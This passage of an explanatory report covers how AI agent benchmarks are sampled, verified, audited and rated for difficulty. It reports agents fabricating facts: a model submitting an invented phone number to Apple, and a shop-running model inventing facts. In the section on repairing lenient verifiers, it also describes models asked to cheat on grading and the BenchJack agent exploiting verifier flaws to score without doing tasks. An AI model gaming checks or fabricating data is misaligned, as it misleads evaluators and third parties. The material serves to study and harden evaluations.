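Most of the drop in scores seems to come from the harder customers and the decoys. In the airline and retail settings, the last stage alone reduced pass rates by 36% to 55% compared with the explicit versions of the same tasks. When Gemini-3-Flash played both the customer and the agent, its total drop was 53% in one setting and 50% in the other. The explicit tasks were therefore probably not much harder than the originals, despite their new sequences.

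An experiment with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate everyday apps, supports the same conclusion. AppWorld has no simulated customer, so Keren and colleagues adapted the hardening stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.5% on 24 original tasks, 86% on 50 new explicit tasks and 56% on their hardened versions. DeepSeek-3.1 scored 42% on the original tasks and 84% on the explicit ones. Each agent had only one run per set, but there is no sign that new sequences alone lowered the scores.

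New combinations may still be hard for agents, because the explicit tasks spell out each step, which could cancel out the effect of unfamiliar sequences. Pass rates were also 13 to 20 points lower on tasks with long solutions than on tasks with short ones, in both τᶜ-Bench and the original tasks. To isolate the effect of coverage, evaluators could give the original tasks equally difficult customers and see how far scores fall.

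Broader coverage is useful even if scores don't change, because an agent that passes 90% of a varied suite has demonstrated more than one that passes 90% of a suite full of cancellation tasks. A difficult customer also widens coverage by giving the agent a new situation to handle, although the tool sequence doesn't show this because the calls are the same.

### Which range of work to sample

TASTE can only recombine the tools of an existing environment, so its airline tasks can't test whether an agent can draft a contract, however varied they become. To decide which environments to build, evaluators need a list of what agents might be asked to do, and many use lists of occupations.

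The best-known example is OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025). They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, and matched them to its official task list.

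Selecting tasks by wages reflects a judgment about which work matters, and some benchmarks use other criteria. *JobBench* (2026) selects 35 occupations partly by how much workers want to delegate their duties, and *ShellBench* uses requests from people's personal lives, which no list of jobs includes. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations missing from GDPval, but doesn't weight them by economic output.

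The lists can also make a suite look broader than it is. *Gym-Anything* (2026) reports that its 13,000 computer tasks, sorted by a model, represent all 22 major occupation groups in the official US classification. A group counts as represented even if it has only one task, which may cover a small part of the job. Wang and colleagues' measure has the same weakness. By their count, GDPval's 220 public tasks reach 11 of the 23 job families, and all 43 benchmarks together reach 13.

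Counting tasks as well as families reveals larger gaps. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They classify 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work. The skills the benchmarks test most are getting information and working with computers, and they rarely test dealing with other people.

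Wang and colleagues also say that many automatically generated suites capture only simplified fragments of work. Their example is ColBench, which has about 20,000 tasks across ten job families. That is more families than most of the benchmarks in their sample cover, but each task combines few skills. A generator can therefore produce tasks in many fields that are all too simple to test how well an agent combines skills.

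### How automatic grading narrows the range

Wang and colleagues attribute the emphasis on programming to how easily evaluators can specify and check such tasks. *Agents' Last Exam* starts from the official list of occupations but explicitly keeps only computer work whose results evaluators can judge objectively.

The need for grading also keeps the details of a task simple. Dana Reyes, the invented airline customer, had only one card for this reason. A real customer might have three cards, change her mind about travelling, or accept a later flight if the agent offered a refund. Each possibility would make the task more realistic but give the verifier another outcome to check.

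Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR on five differences between METR's tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The environment also seldom changes unless the agent changes it.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) turns such differences into a "messiness" score, giving a task one point for each of 16 features it has. Its tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none had more than 8. Each extra point lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points beyond what the task's length would predict.

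Witkin argues that METR should have led with its results on the messier half of its tasks, where no model at the time had a success rate above 30%. But METR found that agents improved at a similar rate on both halves, which supports its claim about the speed of progress, though only for tasks with messiness scores up to 8. A negotiation between rivals over limited money might score much higher, and METR had no tasks like that.

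Evaluators can still automatically grade tasks with some of these features. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a set of 108 computer tasks, includes environments that change while the agent works. *EnactToM* adds other agents. *CRM-Agent-Bench* can fail an attempt for a forbidden action even if the agent completes the request. *DAYJOB* (2026) provides a brief request and a large collection of files, so the agent has to work out the context itself. GDPval supplies that context in the prompt, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the prompt left some of it out.

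Human graders can judge a wider range of work, but they are slow. A professional needed more than an hour to compare the results of one GDPval task. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to do the comparison, and its choices matched the experts' 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Even with human grading, GDPval leaves out work that depends on communication, unwritten knowledge or a company's private software.

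### Trials in the real world

In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues propose running a few long tasks in real settings and studying the records of what the agent did. They surveyed ten such trials. In one, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a model run a small shop in Anthropic's office, with limited money and customers who tried to manipulate it. The revenue was real, and the model lost nearly all of it through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts.

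In their own project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the team first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Many benchmarks already test programming, so the team was more interested in the rest of the job, such as getting security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and satisfying its reviewers. The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

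The agent needed one avoidable intervention, when it couldn't find login details it had already received. It also gave Apple an invented phone number. A verifier that checked only whether the app was published would have missed this and passed the attempt, and the team found the false number only in a later review of the records. They warned Apple four weeks before publishing their findings, because spammers might soon use agents to submit apps in large numbers.

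The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Preparation took two practice runs, about eight hours of human work and another $50. TASTE produced 278 tasks for less money, and anyone can rerun them.

A single attempt also can't show how often an agent would succeed or which of two agents is better. Other researchers can't repeat it exactly, because websites and reviewers change. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did alone, but Kapoor and colleagues allow it because they want to know the most an agent can do. Without help, a capable agent could fail for an irrelevant reason, such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors.

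Such trials can also cover work that has no known answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The authors rejected both, although the agents had completed all the engineering. Each test requires a good unpublished paper and authors willing to spend time grading, so evaluators can't run hundreds of them.

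Kapoor and colleagues suggest using these trials to find tasks for future benchmarks. For example, one task could test whether an agent invents a phone number when filling in the submission form. This would require only a copy of the form, a real number in the agent's files and a program that checks whether the agent entered that number. The test could then be run cheaply many times.

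## Checking that a task can be solved and is graded correctly

Even a task as small as entering the right phone number in a submission form can go wrong in four ways:

- The task is impossible or underspecified. The file with the number is missing, or the files hold an office number and a mobile number and the instruction doesn't say which to use.
- The verifier rejects correct work. The agent enters "617-555-0142", but the program accepts only "+16175550142".
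- The verifier accepts wrong work. The program checks only that the field holds ten digits, so an invented number passes.
- The verdict varies between runs. The program sometimes reads the form before the page has saved it, so the same attempt can pass once and fail the next time.

Impossible tasks and over-strict verifiers lower scores, lenient verifiers raise them, and unstable verdicts add noise to every comparison.

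All four faults occur in published benchmarks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, whose instruction names one data file while the reference solution reads another. Another task asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but its grading script looks for the drugs' names, so it rejects answers that follow the instruction. Zhang and colleagues, who built Veritas, found a grading program in Agents' Last Exam that gives full marks for a table of transactions even if every transaction belongs to "unknown customer". They also tested MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use in which one judging model grades all 500 tasks. When they submitted the same answers twice, the verdict changed on 72 tasks.

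Tu and colleagues attribute many of these faults to task writers who know one solution so well that its choices seem obvious. In one biology task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instruction never mentions. An agent that keeps them may get a different answer and fail.

### What each gate catches

Evaluators look for such faults by putting each candidate task through a series of tests, often called gates.

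The simplest check is to run the reference solution, which must pass. This catches missing files, broken installations and verifiers that reject everything. A failure doesn't always mean the task is faulty, though. When Zhang and colleagues ran the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed on 22, received no verdict on 10 and could not start on one. They attributed all 33 cases to their own setup. A pass doesn't prove that the grading is correct either, because the verifier may accept only that solution.

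An attempt that does nothing must fail. SynthAPI's filter consists of only this gate and the previous one. The gate needs care when the correct response is to refuse a request. In 24 of the 146 τ²-bench tasks that Zhang and colleagues examined, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, and in 23 of those an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The verifier for such a task also has to check what the agent told the customer.

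The verifier must also reject damaged solutions, which evaluators can make by leaving out a step of the reference solution, changing a value slightly or cutting off the end of an output file. On another 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the verifier accepted at least one damaged solution, and it rejected only 53% of the damaged solutions on average. Evaluators can also test whether the verifier is too strict by making a harmless change, such as an extra look-up, which it should accept.

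Someone has to inspect the damaged solutions that pass, because they may still meet the task's requirements. The official tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted 44 of 133 damaged solutions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the deleted line only printed a message. The other ten exposed faults in six tasks.

A grader must give the same verdict each time it runs on the same result. When grading was repeated three times, the verdict changed on 2 of 140 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Verdicts are likely to change more often when the grader is a model, as it is in MCP-Atlas.

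Having several different agents attempt the task is the only automatic check that tests the instruction directly, because the agents have to work from it. If capable agents interpret the instruction differently, it is probably ambiguous. If every agent fails, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the task is hard or broken.

Finally, a person can review whether the instruction is clear and the grading is fair, though reviewers miss faults too. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68% of them. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest, and a year later another team found that 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. ScienceAgentBench went through several rounds of review with nine subject experts, yet Tu and colleagues found 12 faults in it, which its creators confirmed.

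### A pipeline with five gates

*Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) combines several of these checks to filter generated tasks. Its pipeline, WildAWM, creates a fictional person and fills a simulated computer with several days of that person's files, messages and website activity. An open model, GLM-5.2, then writes tasks that require a website, a command line and connected services such as messaging, along with a verifier, a rubric and a hint for each task.

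Six agents attempt each candidate, three of them with the hint. The pipeline draws them from 18 combinations of three open models and six harnesses. For every attempt it collects three verdicts, one from the verifier program, one from a model that reads the record of the attempt, and one from an agent that inspects the computer before and after. The candidate then has to meet five conditions:

1. All three verdicts agree on each of the six attempts.
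2. The verifier rejects the untouched starting state.
3. At least one attempt passes and uses all the types of software the task was meant to require.
4. At most two of the three attempts without the hint pass. The pipeline labels a task medium if two pass and hard if one or none does.
5. The judging agent keeps its verdict when the pipeline falsely tells it that an independent audit reached the opposite one. Models tend to agree with what people tell them, so this tests whether the verdict rests on evidence.

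One accepted task concerns a technician fitting a display wall in a sports bar. The agent has to confirm the client's approval in a chat, compare stock lists and product specifications with a script, put the right surge protector in a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Two surge protectors have identical specifications, and only the product photos show which one the technician wants. The three verdicts agreed on all six attempts, and the judging agent kept its verdict when challenged. All four of the verifier's checks failed on the starting state. One of the three agents with the hint passed, and none without it did, so the pipeline labelled the task hard.

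The pipeline accepted 341 tasks, of which 273 were hard. Wang and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 53%, which implies about 640 candidates. The pipeline returns a failed candidate to the model with an explanation, and many of the accepted tasks had been repaired this way. Tasks needed an average of 1.2 fixes because no agent had solved them and 1.1 because the verdicts conflicted. The check on the starting state led to only about one fix per 20 tasks.

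The third condition lets a task qualify even if the only agent that solved it had the hint, which may supply something that the instruction should have stated. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem afterwards by running 24 agents, apparently without hints, and each task was solved by at least one of them.

On 100 attempts, the verifiers agreed with each of two stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 92% of the time. They agreed with GLM-5.2 on 95% of them, but that check is less independent because GLM-5.2 had written the verifiers and served as the judging agent.

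To test whether every gate was necessary, the team removed them one at a time and trained a small model on the resulting tasks. The model averaged 31.9% on four benchmarks with all five gates and between 22.6% and 29.3% with one missing. These results are noisy. Removing the check on the starting state cut the average to 24.1%, a surprisingly large effect for a gate that led to so few fixes. The results also measure how useful the tasks are for training, and a faulty task does different harm in an evaluation.

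### What audits have found

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which it selected because its model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs (Moen, 2026). At least 59.4% of the 138, about 82 tasks, had flawed tests or descriptions. Theory Delta, an online guide for developers, attributes 35.5 percentage points of the 59.4% to tests that required details the description never gave, such as a function name, and 18.8 points to tests of features the description left out. OpenAI chose tasks that were more likely to be broken, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks are about 16% of the full set.

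OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Five months later, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, using an automated pipeline to flag likely faults from the task descriptions, models' attempts and the records of their failures. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that the broken tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects.

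Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them from training, or the tests may have been too lenient.

Zhang and colleagues looked for faults in both directions and counted only those they could confirm by running an attempt through the real verifier.

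| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed fault | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 | Accepts wrong work |
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 57 | Accepts damaged or missing work |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 | Accepts an incomplete fix |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 | Verdict changes on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 | Accepts defective output |
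| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 70 | 3 | Accepts defective output |

The low figure for Terminal-Bench 4.0 is partly due to the 33 tasks that would not run, and the rate among the other 33 is 18%. For τ²-bench, the corrected version that Keren and colleagues used lists only 17 faulty tasks out of 136. The two counts cover different sets of tasks, and a verifier that accepts some damaged solutions may still grade most real attempts correctly.

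For Agents' Last Exam, a model read about 43,000 lines of grading code and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one, and 158 survived. Of these, 91 were about grading that was too lenient and 29 about grading that was too strict. Zhang and colleagues then ran test attempts for 70 of the 158, which confirmed 36 and refuted 2. Nearly all of the other 32 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in their setup. Including the suspected faults they did not test would raise the number of faulty tasks from 27 to 62, so 27 is probably an underestimate.

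OpenAI mostly found verifiers that were too strict, while Zhang and colleagues mostly found lenient ones, largely because they searched differently. OpenAI started from tasks that good models fail, which exposes over-strict tests, and Zhang and colleagues used damaged solutions, which expose lenient ones. An evaluator who uses only one of these methods will miss many of the faults.

A cheaper way to audit tasks is to have models only read them. Tu and colleagues built a tool, BenchGuard, that gives models the instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment settings and asks them to look for contradictions. They tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had already corrected 24 faults. Five models together found 20 of the faults for less than $15, while the best single model found 13. But the five models produced 383 reports, many of them duplicates or minor points,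 and someone had to sort through them.

### Repairing lenient verifiers

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents can pass tasks without doing the work. They asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing the models the verifier's code. The models succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 47 of 89.

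*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an auditing agent that can read a benchmark's code. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without completing a single task. It did better on one of the nine, Terminal-Bench, than the models in the other study because it could exploit a weakness in the grading system shared by nearly every task. Neither study measures how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to.

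BenchJack also worked with a second agent that patched the flaws. One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already kept the agent well separated from the grading. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could cheat on fewer than 10% of their tasks, and on none in WebArena and OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop use. Patches were easy to get around on benchmarks where the agent and the verifier share an environment, and those benchmarks need a new design.

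Zeng and colleagues therefore begin by moving the verifier into a separate environment and copying over only the files it needs to grade. A model that can see the verifier's code then looks for ways to cheat, and another model proposes a repair. To avoid making the verifier too strict, each repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer must confirm that the task's requirements haven't changed, known correct solutions must still pass, and a new agent must solve the task from the instruction alone. The cycle then repeats on the repaired task.

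GPT-5.6 Luna made the repairs, and it is a weaker model than those used to test them. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the tasks | Honest attempts | Cheating, verifier's code hidden | Cheating, verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Verifier in a separate environment | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
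| One repair without the checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| One repair with the checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Repeated attacks and checked repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The unchecked repair blocked more cheating than the checked one but made honest attempts fail more often. Repeating the cycle gave the best protection and made honest attempts fail only slightly more often. Still, an agent that could read the verifier's code succeeded in cheating almost two-thirds of the time, so evaluators should also hide that code and inspect the records of successful attempts.

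### Can models write the verifiers?

Many tasks taken from real work come without a verifier. Veritas has a model write one from only the instruction and the starting environment, before any agent has attempted the task. It adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding harness: a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, a searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as law, finance and airline service, and nine principles for writing verifiers. One principle is to check only what the task requires.

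Zhang and colleagues then compared the new verifiers' verdicts with those of the official ones, using only tasks and attempts on which the official verifier had passed their checks. A simple percentage of agreement would be misleading. If 70 of 100 attempts are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything agrees with the official verdicts 70% of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

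Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. If p_V is the share of attempts that the new verifier passes and p_L the share that the official one passes, then

p_e = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V) × (1 − p_L)

Suppose the new verifier passes 20 of the 30 correct attempts and 5 of the 70 wrong ones. It agrees with the official verdict on 85 of the 100 attempts, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. It passes 25% of all attempts and the official verifier passes 30%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.60, and κ is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. κ is 0 for a verifier that rejects everything and 1 for perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one.

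With GLM-5.2 as the model throughout, the results were:

| Benchmark | Tasks | OpenCode alone | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas's lead over the best ordinary harness is small. Zhang and colleagues ran each configuration once, and when they repeated two of them on τ²-bench, κ changed by 0.04 and 0.08. Veritas's improvement over OpenCode alone on τ²-bench is too large for variation of that size to explain. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's own harness did better than Veritas on all three of these benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two.

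The τ²-bench result probably overstates how well Veritas would do in a new field. Veritas's airline rules come from other tasks in the same benchmark, and its banking rules are the titles of the benchmark's own policy documents. Without the rule library, κ fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Zhang and colleagues also used these tasks to help develop the method. They added the two command-line benchmarks only after finalizing the design, so the κ values on those benchmarks, 0.47 and 0.55, are a better guide to what an evaluator could expect.

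### Why generated verifiers reject correct work

On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's verifiers rejected 97% of the attempts that did nothing and 89% of the damaged solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A verifier rejects any attempt that fails even one check, so adding checks helps it catch wrong attempts but also makes it reject more correct ones. If a verifier makes ten independent checks and each has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a correct attempt, it will reject about 40% of correct attempts. Without the nine principles, the model wrote more checks for τ²-bench and κ fell to 0.25, well below OpenCode alone.

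Many of the mistaken checks are guesses about details the task doesn't specify. In one airline task, a customer wants to use her full free baggage allowance. Without Veritas's additions, Claude Code found no bags on similar bookings in the database, concluded that the allowance was zero, and wrote a verifier that rejected the correct booking with one bag. With the additions, it found a rule linking the allowance to membership level and required one bag.

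The wrong attempts in this experiment were also fairly easy to recognise. In one task, an agent must predict which positions in six protein sequences have a certain feature. Qwen Code, another ordinary harness, produced a verifier that relied on an incorrect guess at the answer and rejected the reference solution. Veritas's verifier checked only the format and whether each position held the right kind of amino acid. It gave the right verdict on all seven attempts because the wrong ones had missing or damaged answer files, but it could accept a correctly formatted list of wrong positions from a real agent. Generated verifiers may therefore be more lenient in practice than the results suggest.

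Running the verifier on a reference solution would expose most of the wrong rejections on Terminal-Bench. Veritas doesn't use a reference solution, but builders that start from a known answer already have one. They can fix the verifier if it rejects that solution, then run it on damaged solutions to check that the fix hasn't made it too lenient.

### Who checks the checker

A model that checks tasks needs checking as well. In WildAWM, GLM-5.2 both writes the verifier and acts as the judging agent, so if it repeats the same misreading, all the verdicts could agree on the wrong answer. SynthAPI has the same risk. Telling the judge that it is mistaken may not reveal the error, because a judge can be confident and wrong. Using a different model as the judge reduces the risk, but models trained on similar data may share misunderstandings.

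Evaluators can test a checker by running it on verifiers whose faults they already know. Zhang and colleagues ran their checker, an auditing model, on one correct verifier and one with a planted fault. It reported no faults in the first and found the fault in the second. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but an evaluator could plant a hundred faults and count how many the checker finds. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the share it finds is likely to be an upper limit on the share of real faults it would find.

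A passed or failed attempt that anyone can rerun is stronger evidence of a fault than a model's opinion, but it doesn't settle every case. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 44 damaged solutions ran and passed, and someone still had to read the instructions to decide that 34 of them were acceptable.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the biology task with the two dropped samples, all five models noticed the omission, but the expert reviewers had not marked it. In another task, the experts added a requirement about number format even though the grading already accepted both formats. People and models make different mistakes, so the cases where they disagree are good ones for reviewers to check.

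Reviewers should also examine a fairly large random sample of the tasks on which all the checkers agree, to catch mistakes the checkers share. If a reviewer examines 30 tasks and finds no faults, as many as 10% of the suite could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a fault, and both figures assume that the reviewer misses nothing.

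## Measuring and raising difficulty

Evaluators who know that a task is sound still need to know how hard it is. They can time skilled people on it, or run agents on it and record the pass rate. They can also estimate its latent difficulty, a number they infer from which agents passed and failed each task in a large set.

### Human time

METR measures difficulty by human time and models an agent's chance of completing a task as

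P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. Then (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives

t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.7, an invented value, the 80% horizon is about 1.7 hours and the 99% horizon is about one minute. The agent would still fail about one in seven tasks that take a person an hour.

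METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. This horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon of 12 hours, because fitting other reasonable curves changed it more, by a factor of 2. Errors in the human times also push the 80% horizon down. If a task listed at 30 minutes really takes three hours, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task.

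METR also found that a single β shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate β for each model. With a shared β, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so reporting both adds no information about how models differ.

The time a task takes a human is an easy measure of difficulty to understand, and it doesn't change when agents improve. But human times are expensive to collect, and even measured times are noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true time.

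The time a task takes people also measures its difficulty for people, which can differ from its difficulty for agents. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though they can complete software tasks that take a person many hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the preference for tasks a program can grade makes horizons overstate how much real work an agent can do. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. That is a good reason not to apply a horizon from one kind of work to another, but human time can still be a sensible way to order the tasks within a suite.

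### Pass rates and latent difficulty

Measuring a pass rate takes an agent and some computing time, but no people. However, the rate depends on the agent as much as on the task. One agent may pass a task 30% of the time and another 80%, and the same agent may do better in a different harness.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, separates the two. In its two-parameter version, each agent has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a pass is

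P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An agent whose ability θ equals the task's difficulty b passes half the time. Discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of a pass rises with ability. If a is 0, strong and weak agents pass equally often, so the task can't be used to distinguish them. A fitting program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best explain all the recorded passes and failures. METR's curve uses the same formula, with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability, except that the slope is fitted for each agent instead of each task.

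The formula also gives the amount of information in each result. If an agent's ability rises by a tiny amount δ, its chance of passing rises by aP(1 − P)δ. Chance alone gives a single result a variance of P(1 − P). Statisticians define the information as the square of the rate of change divided by the variance:

I = (aP(1 − P))² / (P(1 − P)) = a²P(1 − P)

A task that an agent passes half the time provides 0.25a² of information about the agent's ability, where a is the task's discrimination. A task that it passes 98% of the time provides 0.0196a², so with equal discrimination an evaluator would need about 13 of these easy tasks to learn as much as from one task at 50%. A task with a 2% pass rate is as uninformative as one with a 98% pass rate, so a suite can also be too hard for comparing current agents, though its tasks may become useful for later ones.

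Evaluators need results from many agents of different strengths to estimate latent difficulty, and the estimate has no meaning outside that set of results.

### Estimating human time without people

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tried to make latent difficulty interpretable by converting it to human time. They fitted the two-parameter model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, which covered 51% of the possible pairs of AI model and task. On METR's tasks, latent difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, and the fitted line explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty meant that a person needed 2.26 times as long. They could then use the line to estimate a human time for any task in the other benchmarks without timing anyone.

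They tested the method on Cybench, a set of hacking competition challenges, which records how long the first people to solve each challenge took. Their estimates explained 45% of the variation, and 92.3% of them were within a factor of two of the recorded time. That percentage matches 12 of 13 tasks, or 24 of 26, so the sample was probably small. Two simpler methods did worse. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro's estimates from the task descriptions were consistently too high, and estimates from raw pass rates were much too low.

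The weaker fit on Cybench is probably closer to what an evaluator should expect on a new benchmark. METR's tasks range from about a second to many hours, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Within a narrower range, task length can fail to predict difficulty. Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems.

Liu and colleagues also had to leave out every Cybench challenge that no model solved. If every agent fails a task, the results show that it is too hard for the best agent, but not by how much, so the method works worst for the tasks evaluators most want to measure.

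WeirdML is a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems. Its creator could not afford to time people on the tasks, so he asked four language models to estimate the times. He gave the models each task's description and examples of code that had reached various scores, and they estimated how long a typical AI researcher without AI assistance would need to reach each of five scores between 25% and 95%. Their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. He had estimated times for three of the tasks himself beforehand, and his estimates were about three times lower than the models' for the 25% score and eight times lower for the 95% score.

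Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML using the models' time estimates, but it would be roughly 5 to 13 hours with the creator's corrections. The doubling time changes much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7, because an error that inflates all the times by a similar factor doesn't affect the rate of growth. BRIDGE gives a doubling time of about six months. As with METR's horizons, the trend is more reliable than the figure for any one agent. Nobody has checked WeirdML's times by having people do the tasks.

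WeirdML results also give evidence that human time alone doesn't determine difficulty. GPT-5 had a shorter time horizon for reaching high scores on the benchmark than for low ones. WeirdML's creator suggests that a high score may depend on one clever idea, while a low score may only take a lot of routine code, which models write quickly. Errors in the time estimates could also explain the difference.

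### What makes a software issue hard

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) examines why some tasks are harder than others, using 45,769 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-rebench. One agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands harness, had attempted each task about five times. It solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 17.7% on some and 32.5% on none.

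Al-Haque and Johnson measured 54 features of each task and trained a program to predict whether the agent would solve it at least once. Given one task the agent had solved and one it hadn't, the program ranked them correctly 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 85% of the time using only features of the reference solution, 84% using only features of the project's files and folders, and 60% using only the wording of the instruction.

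The best predictors of failure were a fix that deleted many lines, edits in many separate places, and long distances between those places. Wording mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one feature of the wording was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of those tasks, but for only 7% of the hardest ones.

A generator can use these results by choosing bugs that are spread across a large project. But the results for project features may partly reflect broken tasks. Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task, not by project, so the same project could appear in both the training and the test data. With about 29 tasks per project, the program could learn that the agent usually fails in a certain project without learning whether the code is hard to navigate or the tests don't work. The study also covers only one agent and mostly Python code, and an agent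 that searches files differently might find other tasks hard.

### What each kind of difficulty tests

Chaining more steps, as AgentSynth does, lowers the pass rate but mainly tests reliability. An agent that completes each step 99% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

This calculation assumes that every mistake makes the agent fail the task and that mistakes are equally likely at every point in the task. Agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and METR's curve falls more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. If an agent passes half of all 12-hour tasks, a constant failure rate predicts that it will pass 25% of 24-hour tasks, while METR's formula with β at 0.7 predicts 38%. METR also tries to choose long tasks that don't simply split into short, separate ones.

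Withholding information tests whether an agent can work out what a request means and find the missing details. In one task from *AutoGym*, a task generator from Amazon, a purchasing manager for metal parts doubts a report that his Asia-Pacific suppliers are doing fine and asks whether they are "actually hitting the mark this quarter". The agent has to work out which suppliers, which quarter and which measure he means, then find the company's target. The intended answer is that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25%, arrived on time, below the 90% target.

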